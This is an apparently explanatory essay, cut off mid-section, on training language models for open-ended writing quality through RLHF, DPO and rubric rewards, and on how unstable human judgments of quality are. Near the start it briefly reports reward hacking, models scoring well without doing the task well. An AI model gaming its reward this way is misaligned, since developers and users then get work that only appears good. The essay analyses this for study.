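# Training AI toward open-ended quality when human judgments of quality are unstable

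## How is a model trained when no answer can be checked?

A large language model first learns to predict text. This stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of writing and lets the model continue almost any passage, good or bad. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, much of which relies on reward. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training procedure shifts the model toward answers that score well. For stories, poems and jokes, that score has mostly come from people's opinions or from a machine's imitation of them.

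Answers in mathematics are easy to check. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050, for example, and any other answer is wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual way to train on such problems. The model must put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule checks whether it is right. For programming problems, a compiler does the checking. DeepSeek kept learned scorers out of this part of the training because it had seen models exploit them through reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task well.

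*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A program could confirm that the story contains a bear and a seal, but not that it is any good. Thousands of stories would meet the request, and two careful readers might rank them in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Open-ended quality is how good a piece of work is when many different answers can be good and nobody can check any of them as correct.

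### From comparisons to a score

The standard method for such tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. Raters, people whose judgments help to train or test a model, then ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, judgments of which of two outputs is better, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 of them. Comparisons have a practical advantage over examples because a rater who can't write a good story about a bear may still be able to pick the better of two.

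No team of raters could read everything a model writes during training. The developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that reads an output and gives it a single number, which then stands in for the raters. To get from choices to numbers they need a rule connecting the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which, on a different scale, also underlies chess ratings. Write s(A) for the score of story A. Then

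P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose story A scores 1.5 and story B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so a rater should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P(the story the rater chose beats the other one), and training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as possible. If seven raters out of ten chose A, and no other comparison affected the two scores, the best-fitting gap between them would be the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. A real reward model is a neural network that takes text as input, so what it learns from one pair also affects how it scores stories that no rater has seen.

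The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) names two strong assumptions in the formula, that preferences depend only on the difference between scores and that they are transitive. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1, so A leads C by about 2 and has to beat it 88% of the time. People's preferences don't always fit this pattern. A reader might like A better than B for its jokes, B better than C for its ending, and C better than A for its language, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences. The formula also doesn't account for who made each choice. A 73% could mean that 73 raters in 100 always prefer A, or that every rater prefers A about 73% of the time.

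In the last step the language model writes, the reward model scores, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the raters saw. A setting, β, fixes the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact form of the model that best satisfies both demands:

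new probability of a story ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write stories A and B, which have a gap of 1. Under this formula, with β at 1, the optimal model writes A 73 times for every 27 times it writes B, which is exactly the split among the raters. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so B almost disappears even though raters chose it more than a quarter of the time. Real training runs do not reach exactly this optimum, but they tend toward it. This is one way to get mode collapse, a trained model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time when many would do.

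### Doing without the reward model, or without the raters

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. The formula above expresses the new model in terms of the scores, and one can just as well solve it for the scores:

score of a story = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when one story's score is subtracted from another's. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves only the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the raters' choices. The reward is now implicit in how much more or less likely training has made each story. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO removes the error from a reward model that scores unfamiliar text wrongly, but keeps the error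 from reducing pairwise choices to a single scale.

Another way to save money is to replace the human raters with an AI judge, a language model that grades an output or picks the better of two. In the simplest version, the judge gives each output a mark from 1 to 10. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead. The model being trained writes a batch of stories for the same request, a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of the others that it beats. This is cheap enough to run throughout training. But any taste the judge has comes from its own training, which may well have included human preference comparisons.

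Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and have an AI judge decide, yes or no, whether the answer meets it. The reward is then

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

They developed this method for medicine and science, with weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. For the bear story, the essential criterion might be that the bear befriends a seal and goes home, the pitfall might be stock phrases, the important criterion might be an ending that isn't obvious, and the optional one might be a distinctive voice for the seal. A story that meets the essential and important criteria, but is full of stock phrases and gives the seal no distinctive voice,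 earns 1.7 out of 2.9, or 0.59.

Gunjal and colleagues note that a checkable answer can be treated as a rubric with one criterion, "matches the known answer". That is true, but it makes the mathematics problem and the story look more alike than they are. The plot requirement in the example is nearly as easy to check as a sum. Whether an ending is obvious is a matter of opinion, and so is the decision to give that criterion a weight of 0.7. A rubric still depends on someone's taste, but it breaks the judgment of quality into smaller judgments, some of them much easier, and lets people see the weights and argue about them.

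Developers have nonetheless moved toward training with rubrics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a reward model to score creative writing. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with rubrics and a judge, which is the same model that is being trained. It still uses a small set of human annotations. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) calls training with rubrics "increasingly" the default recipe for open-ended tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists several systems that apply it to writing, including one whose judge compares pairs of texts using written principles.

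### Three kinds of instability

All these methods assume that human judgments contain something stable to learn. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that RLHF assumes that each person has a preference about the output, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. Each of these assumptions can fail for creative work.

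Raters disagree with each other. One wants the bear story to end on a joke, while another wants the parting from the seal to hurt. Both may have steady tastes, in which case the rater pool (the group whose judgments the developers combine) contains more than one ranking. Or the two may be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and "the better story" surely leaves at least as much room for interpretation. Clearer instructions might settle a disagreement about what the question means, but not a real difference in taste.

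A rater shown the same two stories a month later may also choose differently. Perhaps they had no opinion and clicked because the form required it. Or they may have had a constructed preference, one formed when the question was asked from whatever stood out at that moment. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on some of these answers, since a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference. The problem is choices that depend on the wording of the question or the order of presentation. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) concludes that random slips average out over many comparisons, but constructed preferences do not, because framing and context push them in a systematic direction. Collecting more data of the same kind then only makes the reward model more confident in the error.

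Finally, verdicts are path dependent: they depend on earlier events and their order, including what other people have said. A reader may think better of a story after hearing that others loved it, then pass that praise on to the next reader, so a rerun could have ended differently. This instability is the hardest to detect within a dataset because it can produce excellent agreement. If fifty people followed the same early rating, they would agree with each other and might well agree with themselves a month later. Only a second run from a different start would show that the verdict could have gone the other way.

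### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people who toss coins over pairs of stories will agree half the time. The common remedy is kappa, which corrects for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa works for any number. Kappa can also compare one rater's choices on two occasions.

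When raters choose between two options and pick each half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then κ = 2Po − 1, where Po is raw agreement, so Po = (1 + κ)/2. A kappa of 0.08 therefore means 54% raw agreement, four points above chance, and a kappa of 0.41 means 70.5%. Both values come from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), who asked two groups of readers to choose between literary excerpts for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They shuffled the left and right positions on every trial, so an even split is a fair assumption if choices are counted as left or right. If raters instead pick one label 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68%, and a kappa of 0.08 means 71% raw agreement.

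Even in the balanced case, quite different situations can produce the same low kappa. If the raters split in the same proportion on every pair, with a share m in the majority, kappa equals (2m − 1)², so 0.08 corresponds to a 64% majority on every pair and 0.41 to an 82% majority. A reward model with enough comparisons could easily detect a 64% majority. But kappa would also be 0.08 if the raters were unanimous on 8% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, and the model would then have almost no shared preferences to detect.

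### The intended and the acquired target

The intended target is what the developers want the model to aim at, which for creative writing is presumably good writing. The acquired target is the ranking of outputs that the trained model behaves as if it were maximising. With the sum from 1 to 100, the two hardly differ. With the bear story, every step of training can make them differ. Raters may choose for reasons that have little to do with quality. The reward model then has to fit their divided choices onto one scale, and the result can resemble a Borda count (a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others) more than any one reader's taste. Optimisation then leads the model to produce text that no rater judged.

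Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds that preferences from non-expert raters cannot certify that work is of expert quality, so a model could satisfy its raters completely and still fall short of the intended target.

A model trained on unstable human judgments may learn to rank outputs by quality, as intended, if raters can perceive quality despite the noise. It may instead learn an average of tastes that no actual reader holds, a preference for the familiar, or the habits of the people who happened to be asked. Which of these it learns affects what developers should do next. Hiring more raters from the same pool would give a more precise estimate of the pool's average, but it would not correct a shared preference for the familiar.

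## Do people agree about creative quality, with each other and with themselves?

Psychologists measured agreement about creative work long before anyone trained a language model on such judgments, and many of them report that people agree rather well. Much of the evidence comes from the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982. She gave up the search for objective criteria of creativity. Under her definition, which *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) quotes, a work is as creative as "appropriate observers" agree it is when each judges it alone. The observers must know the kind of work they are judging, so poets might judge poems.

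*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes the procedure. Everyone in a study does the same open-ended task, such as making a collage or writing a story, and judges score the results for creativity. Each judge works alone, sees the works in a different random order, and compares them with one another rather than with the masterpieces of the field. The researcher gives the judges no criteria or training, since agreement after training might only show that the training had worked. When the task is new, judges also score technical skill, so the researcher can check whether they simply rated well-made works as creative.

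Under this definition, a panel's agreement settles whether something is creative, at least for the panel's own time and place, and if the panel splits, there is no further fact for the researcher to find. That would suit anyone who wants to train a model on people's judgments, because the raters' consensus would be the intended target. But that target depends on who counts as an appropriate observer.

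Researchers usually report agreement as a reliability, the correlation expected between a panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size drawn from the same kind of people. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, write that expert panels typically exceed 0.70 and often reach the 0.90s. In one of Amabile's first studies, three panels, made up of psychologists, artists and art teachers, judged collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. Reliability ranged from 0.73 for the psychologists to 0.88 for the art teachers. Agreement between the panels was weaker. The artists' scores correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' scores and at only 0.44 with the psychologists'.

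Kaufman and his co-authors then compared experts with novices directly. In their 2008 study, 205 college students had ten minutes to write a science-fiction haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students scored the poems, using their own sense of what is creative. The student raters looked more reliable than the poets, at 0.935 against 0.832. But the two groups' average scores correlated at only 0.22, so replacing the poets with students would have produced a very different ranking.

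Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, did the same with ten-minute short stories. Ten writers reached a reliability of 0.924 and 106 students reached 0.925, and this time the two groups' averages correlated at 0.71. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students are closer to experts on fiction because more of them read it. That is plausible, but two tasks are limited evidence. Other comparisons are mixed. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of fashion illustrations that found no difference in agreement between three experts and three novices, and another in which novices and professional critics rated films very similarly.

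### From a panel to a single rater

The students' high reliability owes a great deal to their number. Suppose each score has a part that all the raters share and a part peculiar to the individual rater. Averaging leaves the shared part alone but shrinks the individual part, because one rater's enthusiasm offsets another's dislike. If r is the share of the variance in one rater's scores that is common to all raters, and the individual parts are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

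R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Here r is also the correlation one would expect between two single raters. Solving for it gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five graduate students rate 200 Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, on a scale from 1 to 3. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. For overall creativity, the reliability of the five raters' average was 0.489. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one rater (0.489 / (5 − 4 × 0.489)). Reaching 0.9 would take the average of about 47 such raters.

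These raters had written criteria and a calibration session, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. The criteria did matter, though. The figure for one rater works out at 0.20 for elaboration, which the instructions tied to concrete and sensory details, but only 0.12 for originality. The short texts and coarse scale may be part of the problem. Reliability also depends on the range of the material, as Kaufman and colleagues point out. Raters who see both excellent and terrible stories will agree more than raters who see only competent ones. This matters for post-training, where people often compare two fluent, on-topic outputs from the same model.

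A correlation of 0.16 is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into preference comparisons. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two raters with correlation r put a random pair of works in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For 0.16 that is about 55%, when coin tosses would give 50%. The same conversion for Kaufman's two studies gives the following:

| Works | Panel | Reliability of the average | Implied for one rater | Chance that two raters order a pair the same way |
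|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 10 writers | 0.924 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Short stories | 106 students | 0.925 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Poems | 10 poets | 0.832 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Poems | 106 students | 0.935 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Persian texts | 5 graduate students | 0.489 | 0.16 | 55% |

The panels of writers and students rated the stories with nearly the same reliability, but an individual writer's scores contained about five times as much shared variance as an individual student's. Laypeople's agreement isn't always low. In another of Amabile's studies, 14 students with no training in art rated 20 collages with a panel reliability of 0.93, or about 0.49 for a single rater.

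The students' judgments are still informative when pooled. Two panels of 106 students would order a random pair of stories the same way about 88% of the time. A reward model also learns from many raters and many similar texts, so it can pick up a weak common tendency that no single rater shows clearly. But the ranking it recovers is the group's, and an individual student would often disagree with it and may not have wanted a model trained to follow it.

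### Shared and private taste

A low correlation between two raters has at least two possible causes. The raters may have settled but different tastes, or their scores may be mostly noise. Researchers who study beauty have dealt with this by dividing taste into a shared part and a private part. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* explains that people would be expected to agree more if beauty depended on objective features, and less if it depended on each person's own history. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced a way to measure the shared and private parts.

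The method needs people to rate the same things twice. Ignore for simplicity that some people give higher scores across the board, and let the variance of the scores consist of a shared part S, a private part P and noise, adding up to 1. Two different people have only the shared part in common, so the correlation between them is S. One person's scores on two occasions have both the shared and the private part in common, so that correlation is S + P. The private share of stable taste is therefore

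P / (S + P) = 1 − (correlation between people) / (correlation of people with themselves)

If people's ratings correlate at 0.3 with other people's and at 0.6 with their own earlier ratings, taste is half private and half shared. Hönekopp (2006) found roughly this split for the attractiveness of faces.

Taste in art seems to vary more from person to person. The psychologist Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about architecture and artworks. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* describes the same pattern in the wider literature, with high agreement on faces and natural landscapes and much less on abstract images. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* studied 22 classically trained singers, who sang melodies as lullabies, pop songs and arias and also spoke the words, and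 found that listeners' tastes in these voices were highly individual.

The exact proportions are somewhat uncertain. *Warm, lively, rough?* applies the index to artworks rated by art history students and psychology students. It gives no confidence intervals, because the standard methods work badly for such figures, so its comparisons between the two groups are only descriptive. The proportions also depend on which faces or paintings the researchers chose, for the same reason that reliability does.

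Studies of creative writing usually don't report how well people's scores correlate with their own scores on a second reading. The students who judged short stories had an implied correlation of about 0.10 with each other. If their correlation with themselves would have been 0.5, then 80% of their stable taste was private. If it would have been 0.2, half of their stable taste was private and most of the variation in their scores was noise. A developer has reason to train models that adapt to their readers if private tastes are strong, and to collect more or better judgments if the scores are mostly noise.

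### Two committees, the same papers

Experts with time to think might agree more. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how much its own reviewers agree. Unlike a poem, a research paper has parts that can be checked, but reviewers also have to judge whether the work is original, important and clear, with no answer key.

In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's decisions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about 26% of the papers. In 2021 the conference repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on about 23%. These percentages understate the disagreement, because most submissions are rejected and two committees choosing at random would agree on many rejections. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kappa, which measures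 agreement beyond chance, was roughly a third both times. The committees had read several reviews of each paper before deciding, so individual reviewers presumably agreed less.

An accept-or-reject decision exaggerates disagreement somewhat, because two committees with nearly identical opinions can reach opposite decisions on a borderline paper. But the underlying scores also varied a great deal. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and attributed about half the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. They also followed the papers for seven years and found that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers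 and bad at spotting strong ones.

If creative work is similar, human judgments could quite reliably train a model to avoid bad writing but help it much less in getting from good to excellent, which is the task that remains once it writes fluently.

### The same judge on another occasion

Robert Hodgson, a retired statistician and winemaker, tested whether expert judges agree with themselves. At the California State Fair wine competition, he served judges flights of about 30 wines, including three poured from the same bottle without their knowledge. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), he reported that only about one judge in ten kept the identical wines within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, which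 fits what Cortes and Lawrence found for papers.

Wine judges can score inconsistently for reasons that don't apply to readers, such as a palate that tires after 20 glasses. But readers may recognise a poem the second time they see it and repeat their earlier score from memory, which would make their taste look steadier than it is. A good retest therefore needs a long gap or a lot of other reading in between.

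Preference datasets rarely allow a test of whether people agree with themselves, because the same person seldom rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for exceptions in two datasets, neither of which concerns creative work. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers in conversations, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. Their study is useful here because it examines what kind of answer a rater gives when no settled opinion exists, and shows how hard that is to find out from existing data.

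### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types, including non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political questions months apart. A constructed preference is formed only when the question is asked, but it reflects real considerations. In a well-known demonstration, people chose option A over option B, then gave B the higher number when asked to rate each separately. Comparisons and ratings of stories could contradict each other in the same way.

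The remaining types are genuine preferences and measurement artifacts, which occur when the rater misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and to predict what the person actually chooses.

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each type differently. They would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair the task where artifacts appear. Only genuine preferences would count fully as training data, and only disagreement among these would make sense to represent as diversity of taste. To tell the types apart, developers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two options, or compare a rater's answers to related items. But these checks miss a rater who consistently reads the question in an unusual way. If one person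 always takes "creative" to mean "strange" and another always takes it to mean "skilful", both will look consistent.

### What the two datasets show

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. For the median rater, 56.4% of the pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure doesn't necessarily mean that the typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

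That conclusion doesn't follow, because the PRISM comparison matches prompts but not necessarily answers. A person who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a bad answer to the same question is doing what the task requires. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs found before filtering, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers, and only 44 of those came from the same model. The 56.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people change their minds.

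The 44 remaining cases are much better evidence that raters sometimes disagree with themselves. In each case, the same person gave exactly the same exchange different scores, which differed by 15 to 90 points and by about 35 on average. One rater gave the reply to a simple "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as balanced or evasive. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question.

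Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, came out as non-attitudes. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers could see no basis for a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that the classification involved interpretation and, more basically, that the 44 cases can't show how common such changes are, because they selected cases in which the scores differed.

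Only four of the cases involved a request to produce something, and all four were classified as constructed preferences. In the case closest to creative writing, a person asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings and received advice on planning a cookbook. The rater gave this response 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The rater's doubt was about whether the model did the task and had little to do with literary quality.

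### When wording moves the average

In PluriHarms, raters scored requests rather than answers, so differences between answers can't explain the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. Across those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases, but by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

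Individual raters were about equally unstable on two of these pairs, but a larger pool of raters would have removed the effect on only one of them, which matters for training. That pair asked how to find security weaknesses in an app, with one version phrased as a question about security researchers and the other coming from someone studying the subject. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the versions, but the shifts went in both directions and cancelled out, so the average hardly moved, from 48.2 to 49.3. For the reactor requests, about 24% of raters changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7.

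The reactor requests may not mean the same thing. One asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power, and a single researcher judged the pairs equivalent. With only seven pairs, the study can show that wording sometimes moves the average, but not how often. A similar problem could arise in creative work if changing the question, say from "Which story is better?" to "Which story is more creative?", moved most raters the same way.

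Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters at the median for consistency and found that the more consistent half rated requests as about 13 points more harmful. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. However, this analysis defines inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. A careful rater who finds some privacy requests harmless and others very harmful could score as inconsistent. So the result shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but it is weaker evidence that the excluded raters were unreliable. Age, politics, education and the other traits the researchers examined predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so they would be of little use for screening raters in advance.

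### The case against worrying

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to six objections, some more convincingly than others. The most technical objection is that better statistical models could handle the problem, for example by including a term for how noisy each rater is or how difficult each item is. They accept this but point out that such a model treats every deviation as noise, differing only in amount. An answer with no preference behind it may look as noisy as one that depends on the wording, although only the second contains information about what the person values. No statistical model can separate the two from a single answer, which is a good reason to collect answers to repeated and reworded items.

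The apparent success of RLHF doesn't show that rating errors average out, because systematic errors don't, as the reactor requests illustrate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers couldn't fix the inconsistency just by removing careless raters, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. Still, some of their own examples look like carelessness, including the high scores for answers that only repeated the question.

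The paper estimates that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would expose raters who answer at random, though it couldn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. The paper also considers the possibility that human feedback will matter less as developers turn to checkable rewards and synthetic data, and replies that people's judgments still shape safety training, personalisation and evaluation. That reply is even stronger for creative writing, because no checkable reward exists for a good story.

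The last objection is that nobody knows how common these problems are or whether they harm the resulting models, and Ghafouri and colleagues largely concede it. They haven't shown that filtering or reweighting raters produces a better reward model. They make a convincing case for testing raters before training on their answers, but their data don't support the claim that most preference judgments are empty.

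### What a larger pool can fix

Adding raters reduces random error, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives how quickly that error cancels out. Increasing the number of student raters from 10 to 106 raised the reliability of short-story ratings from 0.53 to 0.925.

Averaging also cancels out private tastes, but a single score per story then hides real differences between readers. If half the readers love puns and half hate them, a large pool will give a precise estimate that puns make no difference, which is true of none of the readers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) therefore distinguishes disagreement that comes from mistakes, which researchers should reduce, from disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experiences, which they should keep and study.

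Nor can a larger pool turn one group's taste into another's. The formula predicts how well a panel of students would match another panel of students, and says nothing about how well it would match a panel of poets. One can estimate what the correlation between two groups would be if both averages were free of random error, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

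poems: 0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) ≈ 0.24

short stories: 0.709 / √(0.924 × 0.925) ≈ 0.77

The observed figures were 0.22 and 0.71, so even unlimited numbers of students and experts would have narrowed the gap very little. Students and poets were judging different things, especially in the poems, so a developer has to decide whose judgments to use.

Stricter rules can make raters agree more, but the ratings may then miss what they were meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that classified violence on television. The team worked hard to make its coders agree and succeeded, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders applied the rules consistently, but the rules no longer matched what viewers mean by violence. A rubric for stories could fail in the same way if raters agreed closely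 on how many sensory details a story contains, but that number had little to do with whether anyone wants to read it.

Finally, the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is why Amabile kept her judges apart. The assumption is reasonable when people score unfamiliar stories alone, but it fails once they know what others have praised. Their errors are then correlated, so each additional rater adds less new information than the formula predicts, even as measured agreement rises.

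## How much do popularity, order and reputation decide what people call good?

People usually have some idea of what others think of a song or a novel before they try it. To measure how much that matters, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. They could listen to a song, rate it from one star to five, and then download it for free. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

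The website randomly assigned each participant who saw download counts to one of eight separate "worlds". Every song started at zero in each world, and the counts included only downloads from that world. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so if a song became a hit in one and a flop in another, its merits couldn't explain the difference.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, changing only how prominent the counts were. The first time, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each person. The second time, 7,192 people saw the songs in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. In each experiment, about 1,400 people chose without seeing any counts, and about 700 joined each world.

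The experiment depended on participants not already knowing the songs. The researchers left out bands that toured widely, and neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of the remaining bands. The researchers also asked participants about Peter on Fire, a band they had invented. About 14% said they had heard of it and another 2% said they knew it well, an example of people answering a question when they have no real answer.

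### What the counts changed

Popular songs became more popular when people could see the counts. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of the downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that chose independently. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports coefficients of 0.28 to 0.42 with the grid and 0.45 to 0.56 with the ranked list, so every world with a ranked list was more unequal than any world with a grid.

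Success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured how much each song's share of downloads differed, on average, between two worlds. These differences were larger than those between two random halves of the independent group. Ranking the songs increased the differences by about another 50%, although that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Within each world, listeners seemed to agree more than the independent listeners did. Someone who saw only one world would have found a clear favourite and could easily have credited its success to its melody. Salganik and colleagues suggest this is why hits look predictable in retrospect even though experts keep failing to pick them in advance.

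The counts seem to have mainly influenced which songs people tried. With the grid, participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. But once people had listened to a song, they were only slightly more likely to download it if they could see the counts. In the first experiment, 30% of listens led to a download with counts and 29% without. In the second, the figures were 40% and 38%. These averages could hide a boost for popular songs and a penalty for unpopular ones. The difference between choosing what to try and judging it matters for post-training because a rater who has to compare two stories reads both.

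### What "quality" means in Music Lab

The 2006 paper concludes that quality only partly determined success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. "Quality" here means a song's popularity among the people who chose independently. Salganik and Watts later preferred the word "appeal", which they noted is not necessarily the same as quality.

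A third experiment shows why the distinction matters. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international than the earlier participants, and assigned them to two worlds and an independent group. The songs' appeal to this audience correlated at only 0.37 with their appeal to the second experiment's audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

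Music Lab shows that crowds can end up with different favourites from the ones their members would have chosen separately, but it can't show that crowds overlook good music. For a developer who wants a model to write well, even the independent choices reflect only one audience's taste, but at least its members had that taste before they heard from each other.

Listening more widely seems to have made songs' success more predictable. Participants in the third experiment who saw counts listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the second, and the differences between worlds appeared smaller. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening prevented appealing songs from going unnoticed.

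### A market with no taste at all

A simple model shows how much copying alone can affect popularity. Two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each. Each newcomer picks a past download at random and copies it, so the chance that A gets the next download equals A's share of downloads so far.

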